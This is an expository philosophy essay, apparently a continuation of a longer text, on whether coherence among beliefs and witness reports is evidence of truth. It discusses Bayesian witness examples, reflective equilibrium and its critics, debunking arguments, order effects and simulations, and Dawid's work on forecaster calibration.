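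Roche, in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* (2010), discusses a crime with ten equally likely suspects, one of them called Smith. Suppose that each witness names the culprit with probability 0.5, and otherwise names one of the other nine suspects at random. Imagine 3,600 such crimes. Smith is guilty of 360 of them, and the first witness names him in 180 of these. In the other 3,240, where Smith is innocent, the witness is wrong half the time and names Smith in a ninth of those errors, which also comes to 180. One report therefore raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10 to 50 percent.

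A second witness, who has not spoken to the first, also names Smith. She does so in 90 of the 180 cases in which he is guilty, but in only 10 of the 180 in which he is innocent. He is therefore guilty in 90 of the 100 cases in which both witnesses name him, so their agreement makes his guilt 90 percent probable even though each of them is wrong half the time.

| Reports that name Smith | Probability that he is guilty |
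|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 50% |
| Two independent reports | 90% |
| One report and a copy of it | 50% |
| One report and another that has an even chance of being a copy | 59% |
| Two reports from witnesses who guess at random | 10% |

A copied report adds nothing because the second witness repeats the first one's mistakes. She names Smith in all 360 of the cases in which the first witness named him, and he is still guilty in 180 of them. If there is only an even chance that she copied, the probability that Smith is guilty falls from 90 percent to 59 percent.

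Witnesses who guess at random each name Smith with probability 0.1, whether he is guilty or innocent. Two of them will both name him 1 percent of the time in either case, so their agreement leaves his probability of guilt unchanged at 10 percent. Roche points out that agreement among twenty such witnesses wouldn't change it either.

This result is general. Let A be the claim that Smith is guilty, and E₁ and E₂ the two reports. If E₁ alone does not change the probability of A, then by Bayes' rule E₁ is equally likely whether A is true or false, and the same goes for E₂. If the witnesses are also independent, in the sense that the truth about A is the only thing that links their reports, then

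P(E₁ and E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | A) × P(E₂ | A) = P(E₁ | not A) × P(E₂ | not A) = P(E₁ and E₂ | not A)

The two reports together are then equally likely whether A is true or false, so they leave the probability of A unchanged. Lewis concluded that coherence can strengthen beliefs only if they have some initial credibility, meaning that each is somewhat likely to be true apart from how well it fits with the others. BonJour disagreed in 1985, arguing that enough agreement between independent witnesses would establish what they said even if they were habitual liars. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that Lewis was provably right under the conditions just stated.

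Roche defends BonJour by suggesting that he and Lewis meant different things by credibility. On his reading, BonJour counted a report as lacking credibility if it left the claim no more than 50 percent probable. Agreement among such reports can establish a claim. If each witness names the culprit only 30 percent of the time, one report makes Smith's guilt 30 percent probable, two make it 62 percent and three make it 86 percent. But these witnesses name the culprit three times as often as they would by guessing, so their reports have initial credibility in Lewis's sense.

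Complete lack of credibility is therefore a stronger assumption than it sounds. Suppose someone has no idea whether a witness always tells the truth or always lies, and gives each possibility a probability of one half. She is still giving the witness some credibility, though she may not think so, because a liar has nine innocent people to choose from and will rarely pick Smith. The report therefore raises the probability of Smith's guilt to 50 percent, as in the example. It would be worthless only if she thought the witness nine times as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller.

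The council's more serious problem is that its members' judgments are not independent. If the nine members had reached their judgment about the labourers separately, their agreement would have been strong evidence for it. But they all absorbed it from the same upbringing, so their agreement is no better evidence than one member's judgment alone. Brandt raised the question of how much such a judgment is worth as evidence when he discussed reflective equilibrium in ethics.

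### Whether more coherence means a higher probability

A reviewer comparing two bodies of belief from equally good sources can't assume that the more coherent one is more likely to be true. Bovens and Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence makes this hold in general. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, they later ask whether it holds when other things are equal.

Their conditions favour coherence. The witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and their reliability is the same for both sets of claims. Both sets have the same probability of being entirely true before anyone reports them. The measure of coherence may be any formula that uses only the probabilities of the claims and their combinations.

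The numbers below are invented to illustrate how the proof works. Each set consists of three claims, each reported by a different witness. A weak witness is half as likely to make her claim if it is false as if it is true, and a strong witness is a tenth as likely.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| *Before the reports* | | |
| All three claims are true | 10% | 10% |
| Exactly two are true | 30% | 10% |
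| Exactly one is true | 0% | 80% |
| None is true | 60% | 0% |
| *After the reports* | | |
| All three are true, if the witnesses are weak | 31% | 29% |
| All three are true, if the witnesses are strong | 77% | 85% |

The last two rows come from multiplying each starting percentage by one half (or one tenth) for every false claim, then dividing the figure for "all three" by the total. For the first set with weak witnesses, this gives 10 / (10 + 15 + 0 + 7.5), or about 31 percent.

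The first set is more likely to be true when the witnesses are less reliable, and the second when they are more reliable. The measure of coherence has to rank the sets without taking the witnesses' reliability into account, so whichever set it ranks higher will be less likely to be true at some level of reliability.

Erik Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 for the simplest kind of coherence, in which two witnesses say exactly the same thing. He let the prior probability of their claim vary but held fixed the probability that each witness is reliable. Suppose again that there are ten suspects, and that each witness either knows who did it or guesses at random. It is more striking if both say "Smith did it" than if both say "Smith, Jones or Brown did it", and some measures rate the more specific agreement as more coherent for that reason. If each witness has a 60 percent chance of knowing,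 the specific claim is more probable, at 97 percent against 94 percent for the vaguer one. If the chance is only 10 percent, the order reverses, at 33 percent against 45 percent.

Olsson's counterexamples don't apply to some coherence measures, but only because those measures give every case of complete agreement the same score, whatever the witnesses agree on. Olsson proved that no measure can both score these cases differently and always give the higher score to the more probable claim.

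These theorems rule out a universal connection between coherence and probability, but a weaker one may hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all the established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was more probable in most cases. How much this helps a particular reviewer depends on whether her case resembles the simulated ones, which had sources of the favourable kind.

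Michael Huemer published an early proof in 1997 that coherence cannot create credibility, but he later decided that it did not refute coherentism. Huemer (2007), in *Weak bayesian coherentism*, argues that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind both this result and the impossibility theorems. In 2011 he proposed weaker assumptions. The second witness need only be more likely to agree with the first if the first is right than if he is wrong. A report lacks credibility of its own if it leaves the probability of what it claims unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it.

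Coherence can still provide evidence under these conditions. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that both witnesses saw the crime, in which case both name the culprit. Otherwise, both guess. If the first names Smith and the second names someone else, they must have been guessing, and Smith's probability of guilt stays at its initial 10 percent. If both name him, it rises to 57 percent. Together the reports are good evidence against Smith, although either would be worth nothing if the other contradicted it.

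The example also shows the limits of this reply. The first report already raises the probability to 19 percent before the second witness speaks, because the two may have seen the crime. Lewis would say that the first report had some initial credibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Huemer showed only that his conditions are compatible with coherence raising the probability, not that they guarantee it. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (Duddy, 2014) identifies another exception, when witnesses agree on incidental details. If both mention that the thief had a limp, this suggests that they saw him. In both cases, agreement counts because it is evidence that the witnesses had contact with the facts.

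People who reflect also make their beliefs more coherent by adding explanations. Suppose Jane reports that Tweety is a bird and Carl reports that Tweety cannot fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick reports that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield used a case like this to argue that greater coherence can mean a lower probability of truth, since three claims are less likely to be true together than two of them. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied that this argument ignores the evidence the reports provide. Rick's report can make all three claims together more probable than the first two were before he spoke.

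Their reply works only if the explanation has its own source. If someone has no report that Tweety is a penguin and merely supposes it to remove the puzzle, her beliefs become more coherent but less likely to all be true. The council's theory that people owe consideration only to those who share their hearth is a supposition of this kind.

### Coherence that reflection produces

None of the witnesses discussed so far changed their reports after giving them. But in a process of reflection, the person who weighs the judgments also revises them until they agree.

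Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon studied how this happens in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction* (1999). They asked college students to decide an invented libel case, in which a company sued an investor over a negative message he had posted on an electronic bulletin board. The two sides made conflicting arguments. For example, one compared the bulletin board to a newspaper and the other to the telephone system. Before seeing the case, the students rated how much they agreed with each argument on its own. They rated the same arguments again after reaching a verdict.

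The students' assessments of the arguments had shifted to fit the verdict they were reaching. Those who decided for the company now found the arguments on its side stronger and the investor's arguments weaker, and those who decided for the investor shifted the opposite way. An ambiguous case had produced two opposed and coherent positions, much as one would expect from the alternative-systems objection. The effect also carried over into the students' decisions about a later case that raised different legal issues.

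It is sometimes reasonable to adjust one's view of an argument in light of its conclusion. When the second witness names Smith, the probability that the first witness named the culprit rises from 50 to 90 percent. The mistake is to treat this improved opinion of the witnesses as further evidence against Smith. Suppose a detective concludes that both witnesses are 90 percent reliable and repeats the original calculation with that figure. Each report now multiplies the odds of Smith's guilt by 81 instead of 9, and the probability jumps from 90 to 99.9 percent, although she has learned nothing new. A student makes the same mistake if she becomes surer of a verdict because the arguments now seem to favour it, when they seem to do so only because of the verdict.

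Bayes' rule also shows that coherence is weak evidence of a sound starting point when reflection tends to produce coherence either way. Suppose a reviewer thinks a starting point is equally likely to be sound or badly flawed. If thorough reflection makes 95 percent of sound starting points coherent and 90 percent of flawed ones, a coherent result raises the probability that the starting point was sound from 50 percent to only 51 percent. These figures are invented, but the conclusion depends only on the two rates being close. They become closer when the person reflecting is determined to remove every conflict and free to revise any belief to do so.

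Coherence that was present before any revision can be much stronger evidence of soundness than coherence reached through revision. If 60 percent of sound starting points cohere from the outset and only 10 percent of flawed ones do, then finding a coherent starting point raises the probability that it is sound to 86 percent. The reviewer therefore needs to know what the judgments were before anyone adjusted them, and the person who made them may be unable to tell her. When Holyoak and Simon asked the students to recall their first ratings, the students remembered them as closer to their final positions than they had been.

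A written record from before the reflection avoids this problem. Holyoak and Simon could measure the shift only because they had the students' first ratings on paper. But for the council, such a record would show that all nine people agreed about the labourers before they discussed any principle, and the reviewer would still have to find out why.

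## Examining the judgments the reflection started from

If a person's final beliefs all fit together, a reviewer can still ask whether the judgments the reflection started from deserved any trust. She can only examine them using other judgments. Otto Neurath compared people in this position to sailors who must rebuild their ship on the open sea and can never take it apart in a dry dock. W. V. Quine made the comparison an epigraph of *Word and Object* (1960) and applied it to philosophers as well as scientists, holding that neither can step outside all their beliefs to judge them.

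The claim is that a person can revise any of her beliefs while relying on others, but can never revise all of them at once. The valley's doctor can doubt her well test and check it against her record of who fell ill. She can also doubt the record and check it against what the families remember. But if she doubts the test, the record, the families' memories and her own reasoning all at once, she has nothing left to check them with.

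Neurath's comparison explains why any belief can be corrected, but not how people find the beliefs that need correcting. Sailors replace a plank when it leaks. The council had no such sign that its belief about the labourers was wrong, because nothing the members believed or heard conflicted with it. Coherent beliefs can still be mistaken, just as a watertight ship can be on the wrong course. The crew could replace every plank and still miss the port, because checking for leaks doesn't show them where they are heading.

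### Brandt's objection

Richard Brandt objected to reflective equilibrium because a person may be confident of a moral judgment that has no initial credibility. He complained in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think confidence and credibility go together. If they don't, adjusting the judgments to fit each other only makes the person's prejudices more coherent. Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, quote his later remark that the method seems to be just a "re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". The witnesses who guess at random illustrate the worry, since their agreement is no evidence against Smith.

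Norman Daniels replied that Brandt was demanding an explanation too early. People can now explain why eyesight is usually reliable, but the explanation draws on optics and physiology, which scientists developed by trusting their eyes. Moral theory may have to be just as well developed before anyone can say what moral judgments are about and why some of them are reliable. Daniels thought the lack of such an explanation was not yet a reason to dismiss moral judgments.

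This is a fair answer to someone who wants to rule out moral judgments altogether. It is less useful to a reviewer who has to assess a particular result now, because the explanation doesn't exist yet. When it does, it might also support whichever judgments it was built from, as the council's theory about sharing a hearth did.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Brandt's objection applies mainly to narrow reflective equilibrium. Someone who has considered many principles and arguments typically has a more credible view than someone whose judgments are few, contradictory and unexamined. This is plausible as a generalisation, but the council's members examined their judgments for years without changing the one about the labourers.

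### Garbage in, garbage out

Critics often sum up the complaint as "garbage in, garbage out". In a well-known 1980 example from Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett, a gambler infers from a run of heads that tails is due, and also accepts the principle that a run of one result makes the other more likely. His inferences and his principle agree, so the method seems to justify the gambler's fallacy.

Beisbart and Brun answer that nobody should expect a method to turn arbitrary input into sensible results, since people can be justified in believing something false. They do think a method should help a person find the beliefs that are unjustified given what she has to go on. They argue that wide reflective equilibrium can do this because it makes her look for support outside the subject in question. If a gambler accepts probability theory, for example, it contradicts his principle, and many people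 have given up the gambler's fallacy because of conflicts like this. The search for simple, precise and widely applicable principles may also give her a reason to revise a judgment that contradicts nothing else she believes. Some starting points are so bad that the person never reaches an equilibrium, and then the method hasn't justified anything.

The gambler's correction depended on probability theory, which he had other reasons to accept. A gambler who has never heard of it can't correct himself this way, and the council's members had no comparable theory either.

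Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made the complaint more precise in "Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?" (2010). They agree that a method is not at fault merely because it can lead to false views. Jurors who flawlessly weigh skilfully planted evidence may convict an innocent woman. Their verdict is false but reasonable, and nobody would give up weighing evidence because it can lead to such verdicts.

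A method is at fault, however, if someone can follow it flawlessly and still arrive at a view that is unreasonable for her to hold. Kelly and McGrath argue that reflective equilibrium has this fault. They imagine someone who judges that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He may be calm, well informed and confident, and have nothing to gain, so his judgment passes Rawls's filters. He may then adjust his principles until they agree with it. Unlike the jurors, he has no misleading evidence to excuse him. His view was unreasonable when he began, and following the method did not make it any more reasonable.

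Kelly and McGrath conclude that the reflection should start from the judgments a person is justified in holding, whether or not she makes them calmly and confidently. This would exclude the judgment about random killing. But much of the justification that people had credited to the method would then come from whatever justified the starting judgments, and a reviewer would need a way to recognise that source of justification.

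One reply blames the person reflecting instead of the method. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this person to a scientist so committed to creationism that his findings are unreasonable even though he appears to follow scientific procedure. Even if the fault lies with the person, a reviewer who knows only that someone followed the procedure still can't tell whether the findings are reasonable.

Beisbart and Brun accept that coherence cannot create credibility. They require some of the judgments that survive reflection to have initial credibility, which they call independent credibility. They argue that people's judgments can have it because people normally judge fairly well which of their beliefs deserve trust, and that everyone except a sceptic has to assume this. But people who judge credibility well in general can judge it badly on one subject, and the reviewer has no list of those subjects.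 Beisbart and Brun also hold that reflective equilibrium aims at understanding a subject by means of a theory, and that truth is not the only standard for success. Someone who wants to know whether the labourers' interests count is asking for more than such a theory is meant to provide.

### The coherent Caligula

Some constructivists, who hold that what a person has reason to do depends on her own values, think the man's view need not be unreasonable. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, whose one aim is to make other people suffer and whose beliefs and plans contain no error of fact or logic. The constructivist Sharon Street accepts that this Caligula makes no mistake and that, given what he values, he has good reason to torture people.

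Street softens this conclusion by adding that everyone else has good reason to stop the coherent tyrant, and that probably nobody has ever been like him because full coherence is so demanding. A real tyrant also wants to be admired, is fond of a few people and believes falsehoods about his victims, so his cruelty conflicts with much else that he values and believes.

Even if Street is right, a reviewer can't treat a result as correct just because it passed the available tests. Street's standard is coherence with all the relevant facts and with everything that follows from a person's values, and no council has come close to meeting it.

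### Filtering the initial judgments

Rawls's filters are the simplest check on the input. They can catch errors that come and go with a person's circumstances.

Suppose a teacher has marked 200 essays in random order, 40 of them late at night, and finds that the late marks are 5 points lower on average. If the marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, chance alone would typically produce a difference of less than 2 points, so the hour probably affected her marking. If she discards the late marks, she is assuming that she marks better when she is rested. That assumption is sensible, but the comparison shows only that the two sets of marks differ, not which set is more accurate. The comparison also won't reveal a bias that is present at every hour, such as giving too little credit to essays in untidy handwriting.

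In ethics, even the assumption about good conditions is open to dispute. Beisbart and Brun mention Daniels's worry that excluding judgments people make when upset may beg moral questions. This filter could lead a council member to set aside a conviction he formed on seeing a labourer hurt, just as the filter for confidence could lead him to discard his doubt about the sick child.

Kelly and McGrath's proposal amounts to a much stricter filter. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, defenders of reflective equilibrium mostly reject such filters because people would have to settle what counts as a justification before the reflection that is supposed to settle it. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues that the method can secure reasonable commitments without a strong filter, and that dropping Rawls's weak filter too makes it more plausible. Beisbart and Brun would let the judgments in but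 have the person also consider how she came by them. To decide which to keep, she would need theories about when memory, testimony and intuition are reliable.

### Tracing where a judgment came from

Suppose a member of the council finds an old account book. It shows that the labourers once had a say in the valley's decisions, and lost it in a famine year when there was too little grain to share. No present member benefits from the exclusion, so a filter for self-interest wouldn't catch it. But the people who introduced it did benefit, and they would have introduced it whether or not the labourers' interests counted.

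A discovery like this can remove support that a belief seemed to have. Suppose the member had thought the people of the valley were four times as likely to hold this belief if it was true as if it was false. If she would otherwise have given the belief a 50 percent chance of being true, their shared belief raised that to 80 percent. She now thinks the famine would have produced the belief whether or not it was true, so the probability returns to 50 percent.

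It doesn't fall any further, because a belief with a bad origin may still be true. She has to reconsider the question using her other judgments, which fit the harm principle and the household principle equally well.

Her reasoning also relied on a moral assumption, that a shortage of grain has no bearing on whose interests count. Another member who believed that people owe consideration only to those they can feed could read the same account book and conclude that the exclusion had begun for a good reason.

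Philosophers call arguments like this debunking arguments. Peter Singer applied one to two cases in which a runaway trolley will kill five people. Many people would divert the trolley onto a track where it kills one person, but would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments have found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people consider cases like the footbridge. Singer suggests that humans evolved a strong reaction to pushing because their ancestors could kill each other that way, whereas nobody could divert a trolley until the last century or two. He thinks it makes no moral difference how long a way of killing has been possible.

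Most people would probably agree with him about that, but it is a moral judgment, and his argument depends on it. He also has to keep some moral judgments, or he could draw no conclusion about what to do. Beisbart and Brun point out that he describes certain basic moral principles as "rational intuitions".

Street's "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) extends the argument to all judgments about value. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. For example, ancestors who felt they had reason to care for their children left more descendants than those who didn't. Street asks realists how this influence relates to the independent facts about value that they believe in.

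If realists answer that natural selection's influence on people's values has no relation to the independent facts about value, it would be a remarkable coincidence if those values were anywhere near the truth. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. If realists answer that selection favoured ancestors who could perceive the facts about value, they are offering a scientific hypothesis that Street thinks is poor. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not any independent fact makes this care valuable, so the facts add nothing to the explanation. She also denies that reflection could have corrected for selection's influence, because people assess each of their values by means of other values with the same origin. She concludes that realism is false, which lets her keep the view that people know a good deal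 about what is valuable.

Katia Vavova replied in "Debunking Evolutionary Debunking" (2014) that the argument fails on either of two readings. On the first, the challenge is that people cannot show their moral judgments to be reliable without relying on some of them. The same challenge would apply to perception, because nobody can show that perception is reliable without relying on it. On the second, evolution gives people good reason to think their moral judgments are mistaken, but they couldn't see this without some idea of what is morally true. In terms of Street's comparison, a sailor can't tell that a drifting boat will miss Bermuda unless he knows roughly where Bermuda is. If it really is good to care for children and to cooperate with neighbours, evolution has pushed people's judgments roughly towards the truth.

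Vavova's reply leaves room for narrower arguments, in which people rely on some of their moral judgments to examine where their other judgments came from. They can then discover that a judgment depends on something they themselves consider irrelevant. The member with the account book succeeded because she already thought a grain shortage was irrelevant. If she had found only that she learned the belief from her parents, she could have concluded much less, since they also taught her that newborn children count.

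### Taking the cases in another order

Rawls acknowledged that the course a reflection takes may affect where it ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect. A person can look for such influences by repeating the procedure with the cases in a different order.

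A small example shows how much the order can matter. It follows the rules of a simulation in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023). A villager wants a rule for who should receive free firewood. She considers whether a person owns a house in the village, works there and was born there. Her rule has two parts, a typical recipient and a limit on how many of these features others may differ in. She starts with a typical recipient who has all three features, and allows others to differ in at most one.

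The villager has no intuition about a retired man who owns a house and was born in the village but no longer works. She feels strongly that a nurse who works in the village, but rents a room and was born elsewhere, should get firewood. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, she changes as few features of the typical recipient as she can to resolve the conflict without overturning a case she has already decided. If she can't do this, she gives up the intuition.

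| | Retired man first | Nurse first |
|---|---|---|
| First case | He differs in one feature, so he gets firewood | The nurse differs in two, so the villager changes one feature of the typical recipient to let her in |
| Second case | The nurse and the man differ in all three features, so no rule of this form can include both, and the villager gives up her intuition | The man now differs from the typical recipient in two features |
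| Result | Firewood for the man only | Firewood for the nurse only |

Both results are in equilibrium, and the villager used the same starting rule, intuitions and method each time. If she runs the procedure only once, she will not know that the order decided both cases. If she runs it twice, she learns that neither answer is well supported, but not which to keep. She might also notice that the form of her rule caused the problem, since a rule as simple as "anyone who works here or was born here" would include both people.

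Beisbart and Brun observe that people with limited time cannot explore every order. Even ten cases have 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possible orders. But a random sample is often enough. If 20 randomly chosen orders all give the same result, the villager can be 95 percent confident that at most about 14 percent of all orders would give a different result, because 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05.

Anyone who uses this check assumes that the order of the cases should make no difference. That is usually right, although some philosophers recommend considering cases in a deliberate order, a method they call directed reflective equilibrium. The check also does not change the starting judgments. The council would have adopted the household principle whichever case it discussed first, because no other principle agreed with all four judgments.

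### Simulated reflection

A researcher can repeat a simulated reflection thousands of times and vary the starting judgments as well as the order. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, built a model for this purpose. A simulated person begins with commitments to some sentences in a fixed pool and knows how the sentences are logically related. She chooses the theory that best combines account (how well it fits her commitments) with systematicity (how much it covers with few principles). Next she chooses the commitments that best combine account with faithfulness (closeness to her initial commitments). She repeats both steps until nothing changes.

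Simplified formulas and invented scores can illustrate the council's choice. The household principle agrees with all four judgments, so it scores 1 for account, but it needs extra clauses for foster children and widows who have moved away, so it scores only 0.6 for systematicity. The harm principle agrees with three of the four judgments, so it scores 0.75 for account, and it needs no extra clauses, so it scores 1 for systematicity. If account and systematicity each have a weight of 0.4 and faithfulness has 0.2, the harm principle scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70, against 0.64 for the household principle. The members then decide whether to keep the judgment about the labourers. Keeping it scores 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.50, and dropping it scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. The second column repeats the calculation with more weight on account.

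| | Account 0.4, systematicity 0.4, faithfulness 0.2 | Account 0.6, systematicity 0.2, faithfulness 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm principle | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Household principle | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Keeping the exclusion under the winning principle | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dropping it under the winning principle | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Final view | The labourers count | The labourers do not count |

Brandt's charge does not hold for every version of the method. Under the first set of weights, the members drop a judgment that they all share and that contradicts nothing else they believe, merely because it conflicts with a simpler principle. But the same preference for simplicity can lead them to drop a correct judgment. The principle that doctors should save as many lives as possible is simple, and it conflicts with the judgment that a surgeon must not kill one patient to give his organs to five others. The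 weights are also part of the starting point, so a reviewer who doubts the council's judgments has to ask what justifies its weights too.

Beisbart and colleagues report that, in their model, mutual adjustment can improve a person's commitments. Improvement here means doing better on account, systematicity and faithfulness, none of which measures whether a commitment is true. According to DebateLab@KIT's summary of the work, *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, the process always reaches a point where nothing changes, whatever the initial commitments.

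Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used a formal model to study whether people who start with different views end up agreeing. The simulated reflections did not all reach the same result, but they did increase agreement. This suggests that the starting judgments affect the outcome, though reflection removes some of the differences between them. If the simulated people draw on the same sentences and weigh the same qualities, this may explain some of the increase in agreement.

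Baumgaertner and Lassiter found a much stronger dependence on the starting point. They simulated ten people, each of whom sorted 32 cases with five yes-or-no features by the kind of rule the villager used. Such rules allow 128 different equilibria, not counting accepting every case or none. When the ten began with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. The more cases they had intuitions about, the further they drifted apart, because every conflict between an intuition and a rule gave them another chance to change their rules in different ways.

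Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried organising the intuitions around one feature that a case needed to seem acceptable. This helped only when at most about a tenth of the cases came with an intuition. The ten came close to full agreement only when they shared a starting rule, a way of resolving conflicts, a ranking of the features, the proportion of cases with intuitions and the order in which they considered the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to have so much in common by chance.

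Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model may exaggerate the influence of the starting rule and the order of the cases, because the simulated people never reconsider a case they have classified. They made this choice to guarantee that everyone would reach an equilibrium, but it excludes much of the revision that Rawls and Daniels relied on. The simulated people also never talk to each other, and discussion might bring real people's views closer together.

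Every simulated person was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, even in the many runs where the computer distributed the intuitions at random. Reaching one therefore gives no information about the quality of that person's intuitions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter add that several people may reach the same equilibrium because they made similar choices along the way, rather than because of anything about the subject itself.

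## Comparing predictions with outcomes

A person who reflects on her beliefs can also compare them with what happens. If her beliefs imply that it will probably rain tomorrow, she will know by the next evening whether it did, and she can't change the answer by adjusting her other beliefs. This is still an internal check, because the outcomes are among her own observations.

One outcome seldom shows that a probability was wrong. A forecaster should expect rain on some of the days when he gives it a 30 percent chance. Over many forecasts, though, the outcomes show whether other people can take his probabilities at face value. He is calibrated if it rains on 30 percent of the days when he said 30 percent, on 70 percent of the days when he said 70 percent, and so on.

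To measure this, someone groups his forecasts by the probability he stated and counts the rainy days in each group. The figures here are invented:

| Stated chance of rain | Days | Rainy days | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 500 | 52 | 10.4% |
| 30% | 400 | 80 | 20% |
| 70% | 100 | 71 | 71% |

The gap in the middle row is 10 percentage points, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2, so this forecaster overstates the chance of rain when he says 30 percent. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a graph of the frequencies against the stated probabilities a calibration curve. For a well-calibrated forecaster, the curve runs along the diagonal.

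Experienced weather forecasters are mostly well calibrated, according to research that Dawid cites. But calibration doesn't require much knowledge. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who says "30 percent" every evening is calibrated, even if he can't predict which days will be wet.

### Why coherent forecasters expect to be calibrated

Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster must expect to be calibrated. Each evening the forecaster gives a probability of rain for the next day, knowing the outcomes of all his earlier forecasts. His probabilities obey the laws of probability, and he updates them by Bayes' rule. Someone else chooses which days to test him on. She may use any rule, such as "days with a forecast near 30 percent" or "days after rain", as long as she decides whether to include a day before its outcome is known. Otherwise she could pick only the dry days and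 make even a well-calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated.

The theorem compares the proportion of the selected days on which it rains with the forecaster's average forecast for those days. If the rule selects infinitely many days, he assigns probability one to the gap between the two shrinking to zero.

The proof starts from the discrepancy on a single day, which is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for none) minus the forecast. If he forecasts 0.3, he thinks there is a 0.3 chance of a discrepancy of 0.7 and a 0.7 chance of a discrepancy of −0.3. On average, he therefore expects

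0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × (−0.3) = 0

The same is true of every forecast, whatever has happened before. By his own probabilities, the running total of his discrepancies is a martingale, meaning that it behaves like the winnings of a gambler who plays only fair games. The gambler may choose which games to play, but he gains no advantage because he must choose before each result.

The total also grows slowly. Each discrepancy has a variance of at most 1/4, and earlier discrepancies do not help to predict later ones, so the total over n selected days has a variance of at most n/4. The average discrepancy therefore has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n), which is at most 5 percentage points after 100 days and half a point after 10,000. Dawid's full proof shows that the average converges to zero with probability one.

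All these probabilities are the forecaster's own, so the theorem applies to bad forecasters too. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane imagines a forecaster who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. His beliefs are coherent, and he is certain that he is calibrated. Kadane expects this forecaster to be wrong within days. A forecaster's certainty about his own calibration follows from his coherence, so it isn't evidence that he forecasts well.

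### Why he cannot coherently correct himself

Suppose the forecaster also states a median each evening for the next day's maximum temperature in Denver, which is the temperature he thinks the maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. After 100 days, the maximum has exceeded his median 80 times. By his own probabilities, the chance of exceeding it was 50% each day, whatever had happened on earlier days, so the chance of this happening 80 or more times in 100 days was less than one in a billion.

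Dawid shows that a coherent forecaster whose medians have been too low cannot correct them by raising the next one. When he chose tomorrow's median, he already knew that 80 of the last 100 days had been warmer than he forecast, and he gave a 50 percent chance that tomorrow would exceed it. If he now says 80 percent because of the same record, he has given one event two probabilities on the same information.

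He would be in a different position if he had answered 100 unrelated questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury, and only then learned that 80 of the true values were above his median estimates. He could coherently use this new information to adjust his next answers, provided he had allowed from the start that his errors might have a common cause.

Dawid concluded that the weather forecaster should correct himself anyway. He thought people should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as a hospital treats a diagnostic program, which it uses while the program seems to work and replaces when its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. He called this kind of self-correction "intrinsically incoherent" and admitted that it is not guaranteed to produce better forecasts.

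Kadane objected that the theorem describes somebody who has decided in advance how he would respond to every possible history, including scientific discoveries nobody has made yet. No human can do this. A real forecaster who raises his medians may therefore be working out a response he had never considered, which is more reasonable than contradicting one he had already decided on.

### Two forecasters who rule out the truth

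A forecaster believes he is tossing a coin. He assumes that the results are independent, but he doesn't know how often the coin lands heads, so he begins by treating every bias as equally likely. If he has seen r heads in n tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (r + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is heads. Unknown to him, the results alternate between heads and tails.

| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
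|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| His probability of heads | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1/2 | 3/7 |
| Result | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

By the hundredth toss, his forecast is 50/101, or about 49.5 percent. All his later forecasts are close to one half, and half the results are heads, so an ordinary calibration curve shows nothing wrong, even though heads never follows heads.

Dawid suggests a finer test that reveals the pattern: selecting only the tosses that come straight after a 1. The forecaster gives each of these a 50 percent chance of heads, but none of them is heads. He was certain that he would pass this test as well. More tosses will not help him, because he assumes that the tosses are independent and so considers only the number of heads, not their order.

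Passing the finer test would not have shown that he was right either. In the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, a 1 follows a 1 half the time, just as he expects. To find the error, somebody would have to check the tosses that follow two 1s in a row, which are always 0.

A forecaster can make a cruder mistake by considering too few hypotheses. Suppose another man is sure that his coin lands heads either 20 percent or 40 percent of the time and thinks the two equally likely. In fact it lands heads 70 percent of the time, and 50 typical tosses give 35 heads and 15 tails. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 40 percent, because heads is twice as likely on that hypothesis. Each tail multiplies them by 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The odds in favour of 40 percent are then

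2³⁵ × 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 459 million to one

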